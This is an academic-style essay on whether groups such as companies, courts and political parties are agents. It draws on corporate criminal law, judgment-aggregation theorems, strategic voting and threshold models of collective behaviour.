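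Anna Jenkins and colleagues (2014) found evidence that people do sometimes mean the group itself. In the first experiment of *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions to Group Agents*, some participants attributed a mental state to a group as a whole but not to any of its members, which the distributive reading can't explain. In the second experiment, participants read about individuals and groups in a scanner. The brain regions that people use to think about other minds were about as active for groups as for individuals. This is weaker evidence, because those regions would presumably also be active if participants were thinking about the members.

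In *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off* (2012), Adam Waytz and Liane Young reported that the more mind people ascribed to a group, the less they ascribed to its members. People also held a group more responsible for its actions when they ascribed more mind to it.

None of these experiments varied hierarchy. An experiment could easily do so by telling some participants that Acme's owner alone chose a policy and others that the managers chose it after a long argument. If participants were equally likely in both cases to say that Acme wanted the policy, what they say would not depend on the difference that matters most for Huebner's first principle. The existing experiments show that people can distinguish a group's states from its members', but not that they do so for good reasons.

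### Three explanations of the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and several days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. The political scientist Graham Allison explained these events in three ways in *Essence of Decision* (1971).

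Allison's first explanation treats each country as a single rational agent. Far fewer missiles could reach America from Soviet territory than America had aimed at the Soviet Union, and placing shorter-range missiles in Cuba would narrow the gap cheaply. The United States wanted the missiles gone without a war, and a blockade applied pressure while leaving Khrushchev time to back down. List mentions such explanations, in which the two superpowers feature as "rational players", to support the view that states are agents.

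This explanation is short, and one can give it without knowing any official's name, but it fits some of the details badly. The Soviet government shipped the missiles in great secrecy, yet its soldiers built the sites without camouflage, in a layout that American analysts recognised from photographs of the Soviet Union. With enough ingenuity one can find a goal to fit any behaviour, so it explains little to suppose that the Soviet Union secretly wanted America to find the missiles.

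Allison's second explanation is that large organisations mostly do what they have routines for. The units that built the missile sites had only built them in the Soviet Union, where they had no need to hide them, and they built them the same way in Cuba. Routines also affected the American side. The Air Force based its plan for an air strike on existing plans for a much larger attack, and could not promise to destroy every missile. This helped make the blockade look better. Routines explain how a government carries out a policy and which options its leaders have, but they explain much less about why Khrushchev wanted missiles in Cuba.

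The third explanation is bargaining among officials with different jobs, interests and amounts of influence. Kennedy's military chiefs wanted an attack, while Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and the president's brother Robert became early supporters of the blockade. On this account, the blockade resulted from who took part in the discussions and who persuaded whom. This explains the timing and form of the decision, but it requires a lot of information about private conversations, and it can make a government's policy look more accidental than it was.

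Stephen Krasner (1972) objected in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* that Allison underestimated the president. Kennedy had chosen many of his advisers, decided whom to listen to and could overrule them all. Krasner also thought that explaining policy as the result of bureaucratic bargaining makes it harder for voters to hold a president responsible.

Allison's second explanation does little to undermine the idea that states are agents, because an agent can perform badly. Pettit's robot may represent a cup correctly and still knock it off the table, and a state may want secrecy and still build its missile sites badly. Krasner's objection is a more serious problem for the first explanation. If Khrushchev could send missiles to Cuba largely on his own authority, the goals that the first explanation attributes to the Soviet Union might all be Khrushchev's instead. The sentence "the Soviet Union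 wanted to narrow the gap" would then be useful for prediction even though it described one man. A model that works equally well whether "the Soviet Union" names a state or its leader cannot support List's argument that social science gives us reason to believe in group agents.

### The directing mind in English law

Courts have to convict or acquit, so they can't leave several explanations open as historians can. For much of the twentieth century, when a company was charged with a crime that requires a guilty mind, English judges looked for a person whose mind could count as the company's.

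The leading case is *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), decided by the House of Lords. In September 1969, a poster at Tesco's shop in Northwich advertised Radiant washing powder at 2s. 11d., a shilling off the normal price. An assistant, Miss Rogers, had found the evening before that the specially marked packs had run out, and she put out ordinary ones without telling the manager, Mr Clement. He wrote "All special offers O.K." in the record book without checking the shelf. A pensioner, Thomas Coane, had to pay the full price and complained to an inspector. The magistrates fined Tesco £25.

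Tesco could commit this offence without a guilty mind, but it had a defence if the fault was "another person's" and the company itself had taken all reasonable precautions. The judges therefore had to decide whose carelessness counted as Tesco's own. Lord Reid began by observing that a corporation, unlike a living person, has no mind or hands and has to act through people. When someone in charge acts, he said, "his mind which directs his acts is the mind of the company". He described such a person as an "embodiment" of the company rather than its servant or representative.

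Lord Reid thought that this status normally belongs to the board, the managing director and perhaps other senior officers, along with anyone to whom the board has given full discretion over part of the business. Clement had about sixty people under him but ranked below a branch inspector, an area controller, a regional director and the board. Because he took orders, his mistake was not Tesco's, and the company won its appeal.

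The rule identifies a company with the few people at the top, and so turns the individualist's appeal to hierarchy into law. Its effects depend on the company's size. The owner of a corner shop who puts out the wrong packets is personally at fault, but a chain with hundreds of shops and several layers of supervisors can blame a manager. An MP, Mr Fletcher-Cooke, complained about this in the Commons less than six weeks after the judgment, and the minister replied that he did not intend to do anything (Hansard, 1971). Lord Reid had already argued that the result was fair, since Clement was equivalent to the small shopkeeper and could be prosecuted himself.

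Later judges read the rule narrowly. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions* cites a 2018 case against Barclays, in which the judge held that the person at fault must have had full discretion to act independently of the board in the relevant matter. A director does not automatically count as the directing mind for every purpose.

### From directors to senior managers

Parliament changed the rule for economic crimes in 2023, and for all other crimes in 2026.

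| Rule | Whose offence counts as the company's | Offences covered |
|---|---|---|
| Directing mind | Directors and others with full discretion to run part of the company | Those that require a guilty mind |
| Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, from 26 December 2023 | A senior manager acting within actual or apparent authority | Economic crimes such as bribery, fraud and money laundering |
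| Crime and Policing Act 2026, from 29 June 2026 | A senior manager acting within actual or apparent authority | All |

A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in deciding how to run the whole or a substantial part of an organisation's activities, or in running them. According to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), this depends on a person's real influence, not their job title, so it could include regional managers and heads of divisions. Clement, who ran one of several hundred shops, probably would not qualify even now, but Tesco's regional director might.

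The act only has to be of a type that the manager has authority to perform, as when a finance director lies in the company's accounts; the manager does not need permission to commit the crime. Hargreaves (2026) points out in *Section 250* that good compliance procedures are no defence, although they may persuade prosecutors not to bring a case. Prosecutors had not used even the 2023 rule by July 2026, so nobody knows how broadly judges will interpret it.

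*Corporate Criminal Liability under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025* criticised the new rule before Parliament passed it, using some odd examples. If a married senior manager went through a wedding with a business rival to bring the two firms closer together, the company would seem to have committed bigamy. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) gives a more realistic example. If a senior manager fraudulently diverts the company's money into a private account, the company could be guilty of the fraud as well as its victim. American federal law avoids this result by requiring that the employee meant to benefit the company.

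### Blaming the way a company works

Looking for one guilty person also works badly when no individual is very guilty. List discusses the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. The inquiry found that sloppiness had infected the operating company "from top to bottom", but the courts found nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster.

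As Green recounts in *The story of corporate manslaughter*, this and other disasters led Parliament to make organisations criminally liable for homicide. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a prosecutor has to show that the way senior managers organised the company's activities was a substantial element in a gross breach of its duty of care, but does not have to show that any single manager is guilty of manslaughter.

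*Corporate Criminal Liability under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025* uses a hypothetical ferry disaster to show how much the 2007 test differs from the senior manager rule. In a well-run company that is careful about safety, a tired and drunk senior manager presses the wrong button for the bow doors and falls asleep. The company would not be guilty under the 2007 test, because the disaster had little to do with how it was organised, but it might be guilty of manslaughter under the senior manager rule. Both that rule and the search for a directing mind make a company's guilt depend on individuals, so a well-run company can be convicted because of one manager and a badly run one can escape if no director is personally guilty.

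Australia's federal Criminal Code of 1995 goes further than the 2007 Act in looking at the organisation. A prosecutor can establish a company's guilty mind by proving that its corporate culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. "Culture" here includes attitudes and practices as well as written policies and rules. A company with a good safety manual could therefore be guilty if its staff knew that managers expected them to ignore it.

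This avoids the difficulty with French's account, in which a company's rulebook could prevent it from intending a bribe. But a culture is often an aggregate pattern. If each crew leaves port a little earlier than the last because leaving early caused no trouble before, the company may develop a practice of unsafe departures that nobody chose. That practice is no more a goal of the company than a worn path across a lawn is a goal of the people who walk there, though it may be fair to punish the company for letting it develop.

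### Can a company deserve blame?

List rejects the argument that, since no individual was responsible enough for the ferry disaster, the company must have been. A gap in individual responsibility might just be an unfortunate fact. For example, an unforeseeable crush in a town centre may injure people even though the pedestrians, the police and the council all behaved properly, and nobody thinks the crowd must be to blame.

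List instead sets out three conditions that an agent must meet to be fit to be held responsible. It must be able to judge whether its choices are right or wrong and be guided by those judgments. It must have the information needed to make them, or reasonable access to it. And it must have the freedom and control that its choices require. List thinks some companies can meet all three conditions. A company can have procedures for considering whether a plan is permissible, it can investigate the plan's likely effects at least as well as one person could, and its board can consider a safer option and turn it down.

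List also explains why we can't always divide a group's responsibility among its members by the difference each one made. If a board approves a reckless plan by nine votes to two, no director could have stopped it by voting the other way, so this method would excuse all nine. Under the test List prefers, a director is responsible if their vote was a necessary part of some set of votes that was enough to pass the plan. Six votes were enough, so each of the nine was a necessary part of some set of six, and all nine directors share the blame. This is a good way to hold individuals responsible, but it reduces the need to hold the company itself responsible in cases like this one. List's stronger cases are those in which a group reaches a conclusion that its members individually reject.

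*Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* casts doubt on whether companies meet the first condition. People easily ascribe intentions to things that are not moral agents. A chess computer can be said to intend to answer an opening move, and Dennett observed that one can trick an apple tree into "thinking" it is spring by lighting a small fire under it. A group can build logical consistency into its procedures, but the article argues that a group cannot build in moral agency the same way. A robot programmed to follow moral rules would behave well without regulating its own conduct, and so would a company with ethical rules in its constitution.

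This is convincing about a company that applies a fixed set of rules, but less so about one whose staff can challenge the rules, find that the rules have caused harm and change them. The critic can say that the people in such a company supply all the moral judgment, which is Velasquez's objection again. List needs to show that the procedures contribute something to the judgment, and he does not examine a real company closely enough to do so.

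He does suggest that governments could make more companies fit to be blamed. Before a company could run a ferry service, for example, it would have to show that it had procedures for making and acting on moral judgments. If the operator of the Herald of Free Enterprise fell short of this standard, it should never have received a licence. The proposal implies that a company is not automatically a responsible agent.

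### Legal convenience and evidence of agency

Before 29 June 2026, an assault by a senior manager who was not a director would normally have been the manager's crime alone. The law changed on that date, so the same assault could also be the company's crime if it fell within the manager's authority. The change did not affect how companies form goals or represent their surroundings. Parliament wanted to make large companies easier to prosecute, which it could have good reasons to do whether or not any company is an agent.

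Lord Reid acknowledged this when he wrote that the law attributes personality to a corporation "by a fiction". List similarly thinks that companies should have legal rights, such as the rights to own property and make contracts, only because this serves people's interests. A legal attribution can depart far from a company's aims, as the fraud example shows. A company may be guilty of a manager's theft from it, even though the theft serves no goal the company could plausibly have.

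The facts established in court are better evidence than the verdict. In the Tesco case, the magistrates found that a branch inspector visited each shop every week, that head office sent out price lists and corrections, and that managers had to check their special offers and record the results. These arrangements look like a way for the company to track its shops and correct mistakes. The entry "All special offers O.K." might even count as a false representation belonging to Tesco, like the robot's mistake about a standing cup.

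How much the book represented depends on what it was for. Clement made the entry for 26 September without looking at the soap powder, and he filled in the earlier days of that week only after the inspector had called. The book helped to guide what Tesco did if supervisors used such entries to decide which shops needed attention, but it represented very little if everyone treated it as a form to complete in case somebody asked. The judges did not need to settle this, because Clement was too junior for his mistake to be Tesco's either way.

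## Group judgments that differ from the members' judgments

In the Tesco case, the judges looked for one person whose mistake could count as the company's. But when several people decide together, the group may reach a conclusion that most or even all of them reject. List and Pettit's case for group agents depends largely on this possibility, which they illustrate with a court.

### Three judges and a contract

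Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager devised the case, and List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, use it to introduce a more general problem. The judges' opinions are as follows:

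| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a valid contract? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did the defendant breach it? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the defendant liable? | No | No | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent with the law, but the majority's are not. Two judges think there was a contract and two think there was a breach, but only Judge 3 thinks there was both. If the court adopted the majority's answer to every question, it would hold that the defendant had breached a valid contract but was not liable.

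Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit call it the discursive dilemma, because it can arise wherever people answer connected questions together, even without a legal doctrine.

The court could avoid the inconsistency by voting only on liability, which is called the conclusion-based procedure. The defendant would then win by two votes to one. Or the court could use the premise-based procedure, voting on the contract and the breach and then drawing the conclusion that follows. It would then find the defendant liable, although two of its three judges disagree.

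Neither procedure is obviously better. The conclusion-based procedure follows the majority's opinion about the result but leaves the court without a reason for its verdict. If the defendant is not liable, there was no contract or no breach, and the vote does not settle which. The premise-based procedure gives the court a complete set of reasons, but only Judge 3 accepts all of them.

A group can even reach a conclusion that every member rejects. List and Pettit imagine three employees who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They have agreed to buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and everyone could bear the loss of pay. Each employee doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the purchase. But each condition has two votes in its favour, so if the employees vote on the conditions, the company buys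 the guard even though all three think it shouldn't.

### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that replacing majority voting with any other rule from a very broad class would not prevent these results.

Suppose there are n members, with n at least two, and a list X of propositions to judge. The list includes P (there was a valid contract), Q (there was a breach), P ∧ Q (both are true) and ¬(P ∧ Q) (they are not both true). For the court, "liable" amounts to P ∧ Q. Let Jᵢ be the set of propositions that member i accepts, and J the set that the group accepts. A rule F takes the members' sets and produces the group's, so J = F(J₁, …, Jₙ). The theorem states that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

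| Condition | In plain words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The group takes a side on every question | For every p in X, p ∈ J or ¬p ∈ J |
| Consistency | The group never accepts both a proposition and its negation | For no p in X are both p ∈ J and ¬p ∈ J |
| Deductive closure | The group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts, if it is on the list | If J entails p and p is in X, then p ∈ J |
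| Universal domain | The rule works however the members disagree, as long as each member's own judgments meet the three conditions above | F is defined for every (J₁, …, Jₙ) in which each Jᵢ is complete, consistent and deductively closed |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference who holds which opinions | F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = F(Jσ(1), …, Jσ(n)) for every reordering σ of the members |
| Systematicity | The group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question | There is one function f such that p ∈ J exactly when f(d₁, …, dₙ) = 1, where dᵢ is 1 if p ∈ Jᵢ and 0 if not |

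The proof begins with anonymity and systematicity, which together imply that whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on how many members support it. The group must therefore accept both or neither of any two propositions with equally many supporters. In the contract case, P has two supporters, Q has two, and so does ¬(P ∧ Q), because Judges 1 and 2 both deny liability. The court must therefore accept all three propositions or none of them. It can't accept all three, because P and Q together contradict ¬(P ∧ Q). If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept P ∧ Q, since it does not accept ¬(P ∧ Q). But P ∧ Q implies P, which the court does not accept.

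The same argument works for any larger odd number of members. The extra members come in pairs, one accepting both P and Q and the other rejecting both, so equal numbers of members still accept each of the three propositions. For an even number, the argument only needs half the members to accept P ∧ Q and half to reject it. The group must then accept both P ∧ Q and its negation, or neither.

A group can still reach complete and consistent judgments, but only by giving up one of the other conditions. The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, since it treats the conclusion differently from the premises. The group must first agree on which propositions are the premises, and List and Pettit concede that nothing determines in advance which ones these are. One member may be surest of the premises, while another is surest that the conclusion is false and infers that a premise is false.

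Groups can also try to avoid the troublesome patterns of opinion, which means giving up universal domain. Suppose five members can stand in a single order so that, on every question, everyone who answers yes is on one side of everyone who answers no. The person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the majority's answers match that person's and are consistent if that person's are. Discussion might bring members closer to this arrangement, but it isn't guaranteed to.

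A group can avoid contradicting itself by giving up completeness, but it may then leave every question undecided. If there are k questions, a group that accepts a proposition only when more than (k − 1)/k of its members do will never directly contradict itself. With three questions, the threshold is more than two-thirds, which for three judges means all of them. The court in the contract case would therefore reach no view on the contract, the breach or liability.

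Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, doubt that we can learn much about real groups from the theorem. They argue that its conditions are not, in general, natural descriptions of how groups form judgments or requirements that groups ought to meet. They seem right about systematicity, since a court has good reason to treat a conclusion differently from its premises. But List and Pettit do not need real groups to meet the conditions, because they infer that any group that can reach complete and consistent judgments whatever the pattern of disagreement must break anonymity or systematicity. The theorem matters less if the disagreements that force this choice are rare, which is an empirical question about how people behave in meetings.

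### When only a dictator is left

Anonymity forbids a rule that simply adopts one member's judgments. Pauly and van Hees (2006) were among those who strengthened the theorem, in *Logical Constraints on Judgement Aggregation*. Results proved after the original theorem drop anonymity and show which rules remain. Dietrich and List (2005) proved two of these results in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*.

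The first keeps universal domain, completeness, consistency and systematicity. If the questions are connected in roughly the way the contract questions are, every remaining rule is a dictatorship or an inverse dictatorship. In a dictatorship, the group's judgments are those of one particular member, so J = Jᵢ whatever the others think. In an inverse dictatorship, the group accepts the negation of everything that member accepts. The court cannot use an inverse dictatorship. Judge 1 thinks that there was a contract, no breach and no liability, so if the court reversed each answer, it would find the defendant liable for breaching a contract that did not exist. If the court insists on systematicity as well as the other three conditions, its rule must therefore be a dictatorship.

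The second result replaces systematicity with a weaker condition, independence, and adds another, unanimity. Independence requires the group's answer to each question to depend only on the members' answers to that question, but allows different voting rules for different questions. Unanimity requires the group to accept whatever all its members accept. Dietrich and List proved that, when the questions are connected tightly enough, only dictatorships meet both conditions together with universal domain, completeness and consistency.

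The contract questions are not connected that tightly, so the court could instead answer yes to a question only if all three judges do, and otherwise answer no. In the contract case, it would find no contract, no breach and no liability, which is consistent. Every judge would count equally, though a single judge would be enough for a no. However, the court would deny that a contract exists even though two of its three judges believe one does.

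No such option exists for ranking three or more things. Suppose a board of three is choosing a site for a factory:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Leeds | Hull | York |
| Director 2 | Hull | York | Leeds |
| Director 3 | York | Leeds | Hull |

The board prefers Leeds to Hull, Hull to York, and York to Leeds, each by two votes to one, so it has no first choice. If the board copied the court and required unanimity for every yes, it would deny both that Leeds is better than Hull and that Hull is better than Leeds, although a ranking without ties requires one or the other. Dietrich and List treat a ranking as a set of judgments about pairs, and from this they derive a version of a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. According to the theorem, a group must have a dictator if it ranks at least three options, has to produce a ranking from any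 combination of individual rankings, respects unanimity, and decides each pair by the members' views on that pair alone.

Hierarchy is therefore an easy way for a group to be consistent. If the court always adopts Judge 3's answers, it finds the defendant liable and has coherent reasons for doing so, but its view is just Judge 3's. The same is true of the stove firm when the director decides everything herself. So a company's consistent plans are weak evidence that it has a view of its own, because one consistent person at the top would produce them too.

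A dictator, in the theorem's sense, is someone whose final judgments always match the group's. Such a person need not give orders or do all the thinking. The director may change her mind after reading the tester's report and still be a dictator, provided the firm always adopts her final view. Huebner's first principle, on Blomberg's reading, instead concerns where the intelligence behind those judgments came from.

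List and Pettit also describe a more limited authority, held by a person who decides only when the members' votes conflict and whose decisions other members can appeal. They think company directors often have a power like this, which shareholders can challenge by revolting. Suppose a presiding judge could choose which majority answer to reverse, but only if the answers were inconsistent. She would settle the contract case, but the other judges' votes would determine when she could choose and what her options were, so the court's view usually wouldn't be simply hers.

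### What kind of independence this shows

In *Groups with Minds of their Own*, Pettit (2001) concludes from the dilemma that some groups are minded in a way "starkly discontinuous with the mentality of their members". He also denies that our minds form part of some higher collective spirit. To hold both views, he has to explain how a group's mind can depend entirely on its members and still differ so much from theirs.

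On List and Pettit's account, a group's judgments supervene on its members' judgments as a whole but need not match them proposition by proposition. The table illustrates this by comparing the original court with another whose judges cast the same votes on liability. Both courts use the premise-based procedure, and the votes are those of Judges 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

| | Contract? | Breach? | Liable? | Court's verdict |
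|---|---|---|---|---|
| First court | Yes, no, yes | No, yes, yes | No, no, yes | Liable |
| Second court | Yes, yes, yes | No, no, yes | No, no, yes | Not liable |

The judges' opinions on liability alone do not show which court would find the defendant liable. But their opinions on all the issues, together with the procedure, determine both verdicts, so nothing further is needed to explain them.

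This independence is more modest than Pettit's language suggests. An individualist can explain the first court's verdict by pointing out that at least two judges found a contract and at least two found a breach. That is a short description of individuals, like "at least three of them voted yes" for the tennis committee. An individualist doesn't have to explain the verdict by the judges' opinions about liability, which would be a mistake.

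The explanation also has to include the procedure, because the same three judges would have reached the opposite verdict if they had voted on liability alone. List and Pettit take this as a sign that the group has some control over its own judgments. An individualist can reply that the procedure works only because the judges accept it, just as a bank's rules work only because its staff follow them.

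Pettit's case is stronger when a group has to keep to its earlier decisions. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and in September has to decide whether to cut other spending. Suppose the party has ruled out borrowing, and the country's surplus could pay for the tax cut or the extra defence spending but not both. One third of the members want both and would cut other spending to pay for them. Another third want only the tax cut, and the rest want only the defence spending. The party passes each of the first two policies by two to one, but keeping both promises requires cuts that two-thirds of its members oppose.

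If the question about other spending had come up first, the party would have ruled out cuts. It could then have promised lower taxes, but it would have had to reject the extra defence spending. So two parties whose members hold the same opinions could have different policies in September because they took up the questions in a different order. Explaining the difference requires looking at the parties' past decisions and their willingness to stand by them, as well as at what their members think now. Individuals made those past decisions too, but some of those people may have since left the party.

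Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, rejects List and Pettit's argument against reducing group agency to individual agency, and questions the assumption that all agency is rational. A court can act without consistent reasons if it just counts the votes on liability, rules for the defendant and never mentions the contract. Inconsistency becomes a problem when the group has to use its judgments again. A political party can't draw up a budget from promises it can't pay for, and a court that has to follow its own precedents needs to know whether it found a contract. An agent can tolerate some inconsistency, as people do, but a group that never corrected any would have trouble acting on its representations.

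Even so, the dilemma does not show that the court is an agent. A clerk could collect the judges' answers and apply the legal rule with a calculator, which would produce consistent verdicts without giving the court any goals. A group could also be an agent without facing the dilemma. The thirteen people in the stove firm could agree about everything and still have procedures for forming and revising plans. The dilemma does give group agency limited support. If the employees' company buys a guard that none of them favours, its decision isn't shorthand for what most of them concluded.

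### Members who can already do what the group does

Huebner accepts that some groups have minds, but his third principle gives a reason to exclude groups like the court. Under that principle, a group has no mental states if its members' capacities are of the "same intentional kind" as the capacity people ascribe to the group and the group's computations are no more sophisticated than its members' computations.

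Blomberg points out that this principle rules out List and Pettit's standard examples. The court can judge that there was a contract and a breach and infer that the defendant is liable, but any of its judges can do the same. The navigation team's bearing takers, by contrast, each do a small job that doesn't amount to finding the ship's position. Blomberg takes the principle to come from Huebner's view of what a mind is, rather than from a worry that group minds would be superfluous. Huebner thinks a cognitive system consists of connected specialised parts that jointly produce the behaviour of the whole. A panel of judges who could each decide the case alone doesn't fit this description well.

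This is a reasonable view of cognition, but it is hard to see why agency should meet the same condition. Suppose an engineer links three of Pettit's table-top robots so that they vote on which bottles have fallen over and jointly steer a larger machine that picks the bottles up. Each robot can represent a bottle and lift it, and counting votes is no more sophisticated than what each robot does. The larger machine still has representations and a goal and acts on them, so it meets List and Pettit's definition of an agent. Huebner could reply that it has no mind of its own, only three small ones inside it, and List and Pettit could agree while still calling it an agent.

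The principle also excludes fewer organisations than it might seem. A company that combines thousands of sales records, test results and contracts into a plan may carry out computations that none of its staff could manage. Each employee can plan, so the first condition holds, but the second does not. Blomberg suggests that Huebner's project is partly independent of List and Pettit's. A company might respond to reasons well enough for people to hold it responsible, whether or not its internal organisation resembles that of a mind.

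### Whether a shared plan is enough

Ludwig objects that we can explain what such groups do by their members' shared plans. The employees who agreed to vote on the three conditions planned to follow the result. Each opposes the guard but intends to do their part if the votes favour it. Similarly, two friends who toss a coin to decide who pays for dinner both intend to accept the result, although the loser would rather not pay. We can explain why the loser pays without adding a third agent who wanted that outcome.

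This explains why the employees go along with the purchase. It also shows that a group's decision can differ from its members' opinions without the group being an agent, as it did when the two friends tossed a coin. But the coin toss has no further effect once someone pays the bill. If the employees' company records that the danger is serious, and later relies on this judgment when it trains new staff and chooses its insurance, the judgment affects decisions that the original voters never considered.

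Ludwig can say that the members' plan also includes standing by the company's earlier judgments. List and Pettit can accept this, because they think people typically create a group agent by acting together to maintain one set of beliefs and goals. They and Ludwig can therefore agree about what the members intend and do, but they disagree about whether a group agent exists when the plan works. The dilemma can't settle that disagreement, because both accounts predict the same votes and the same purchase.

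### Strategic voting

So far, all the members have voted honestly. In *Eliminating Group Agency*, Moen (2021) argues that we should not expect members to vote honestly, and that this removes the reason for believing in group agents.

In Moen's main example, three academics decide whether a junior colleague should get tenure, which requires being both a good researcher and a good teacher. A thinks the candidate is good at both, B only at research, and C only at teaching. If they vote honestly on research and teaching separately, the candidate wins each vote two to one and gets tenure, although B and C think this is a mistake.

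Suppose B and C care only about the result. Under the premise-based procedure, each can vote against both the candidate's research and their teaching. If both do so, both premises fail and the candidate does not get tenure. One lie is enough to block tenure, because the premise that B or C lies about will lose by two votes to one. Moen also considers members who care more about the reasons the committee adopts than about the result. If the committee votes only on tenure, Moen expects B and C to vote yes, so that the committee will accept that the research is good, as B believes, and that the teaching is good, as C believes.

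| What B and C do | Premise-based procedure | Conclusion-based procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Vote honestly | Tenure | No tenure |
| Vote strategically because they care about the result | No tenure | No tenure |
| Vote strategically because they care about the reasons | Tenure | Tenure |

The procedure determines the result when B and C vote honestly, but when they vote strategically, their preferences determine it and changing the procedure makes no difference. Moen concludes that the group does not control its judgments, so a theory of group agency has no such control to explain.

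The last row assumes that B and C care more about having their praise adopted than their criticism. B thinks the research is good and the teaching bad. The committee adopts his opinion of the research if it grants tenure, and his opinion of the teaching if it refuses tenure and records that the candidate is bad at both. Either way it adopts one of his two opinions, so he has a reason to lie only if he cares more about the praise. Moen's result for members who care about the outcome does not need this assumption, and such members are probably more common.

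List and Pettit know about strategic voting, but they can't remove it by designing a better procedure. Moen cites another theorem by Dietrich and List, which shows that on connected questions like these, a dictatorship is again the only rule that meets some modest conditions and gives members no opportunity to change the result by misreporting an opinion. List and Pettit suggest that groups could develop an ethos in which members approve of honesty and disapprove of manipulation. Moen replies that this would work only if members knew one another's real opinions, and that B and C are unlikely to disapprove of a lie that gets them both what they want.

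This is a good reason not to assume that real committees behave like the court in the example, but it is less clear that it refutes group agency. B lies because of the premise-based procedure. Under the other procedure he could simply have voted no on tenure, so we still need to know the procedure to understand his vote. And members can manipulate a decision only if they can foresee what it will lead to. In January, a party member who supports lower taxes may have no idea that the party will promise more defence spending in June and face a choice about cuts in September. By then, it is too late to cast the strategic vote that would have prevented the conflict.

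Moen also concedes more than necessary to List and Pettit. Moen thinks that if members did vote honestly, we would have to treat the group as an agent to understand how it functions, but the example of the clerk with the calculator suggests otherwise. Pettit's preferred procedure, in which members hear how the votes have gone, discuss any inconsistency and vote again, faces a similar difficulty. Unlike a fixed rule, which can mechanically produce judgments that the members reject, discussion involves real reasoning, but Moen describes it as bargaining between individuals. To answer Moen, Pettit needs to show that members who reason about what the group should think, given its existing commitments, are doing something different from bargaining over what they want. People do sometimes defend a position they dislike because their organisation has already committed itself to it, but how often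 they do so is an empirical question.

Strategic voting might also prevent a group from representing the world accurately. Moen argued in an earlier paper that untruthful votes can give groups false beliefs, and the 2021 article gives an example. Three party members all believe that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them oppose policies to reduce emissions, so they vote against every premise that would support such policies, including the premise that emissions cause warming. The party therefore officially denies something all its members believe. Moen thinks this makes the party unintelligible from the intentional stance, because we expect an agent to form true beliefs when the evidence is easily available.

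People also deny obvious truths when accepting them would be inconvenient, and we still treat them as agents. Whether the party believes its own denial depends on whether it acts on it. If its researchers plan for a stable climate and its ministers cancel flood defences, the denial guides what the party does and works like a false belief. If the party keeps the denial in its manifesto but quietly moves its seaside headquarters inland, the members' real opinions are a better guide to its behaviour than the manifesto.

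## How social trends arise without a collective intention

The members of a court or a party know that they are deciding something together, even if some vote dishonestly. When a riot breaks out, a song becomes a hit or a mixed district becomes segregated, there may have been no proposal to vote on. Commentators still say that the town was angry, that the public chose a new favourite or that two communities wanted to live apart. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1971) cautions against supposing that an "unseen hand" produces such results in line with some popular will. He points out that depressions and inflation also come from the choices of many people but do not reflect a general wish for lower incomes or higher prices.

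### A hundred people in a square

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagines a hundred people milling around in a square where a riot could start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. Rioting becomes safer as more people do it, because the police are less likely to catch any one of them. People who badly want to riot, or who have little to fear from arrest, therefore have low thresholds. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start alone.

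Suppose the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in, which makes two rioters, enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all hundred are rioting. Now suppose the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead. The first person still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so nobody joins.

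Granovetter expects newspapers to describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as "solid citizens" who watched one troublemaker break a window, yet 99 of the hundred people are the same in both. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) adds a crowd in which everyone has a threshold of 1, meaning they would riot if they saw one other person do so, but nobody will go first.

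| Thresholds of the hundred people | Average threshold | Number who riot |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 99 | 49.5 | 100 |
| The same, but with a second 2 in place of the 1 | 49.51 | 1 |
| 1 for everyone | 1 | 0 |

The crowd most ready to riot doesn't riot, so the size of a riot is a poor guide to how much the crowd wanted one. A person's threshold is an imperfect measure of desire too, because it combines what they hope to gain with what they fear. Someone with a threshold of 80 might hate the government but have a job to lose, or might have no grievance but tend to follow large crowds.

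The result follows from an equation. Let r(t) be the proportion of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) the proportion whose thresholds are no higher than x. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. According to Macy and Evtushenko, for everyone in a crowd of N people to join, more than L people must have thresholds of L or less, for every number L from 0 to N − 1. The second crowd fails this test at L = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or less, and the third fails it at L = 0.

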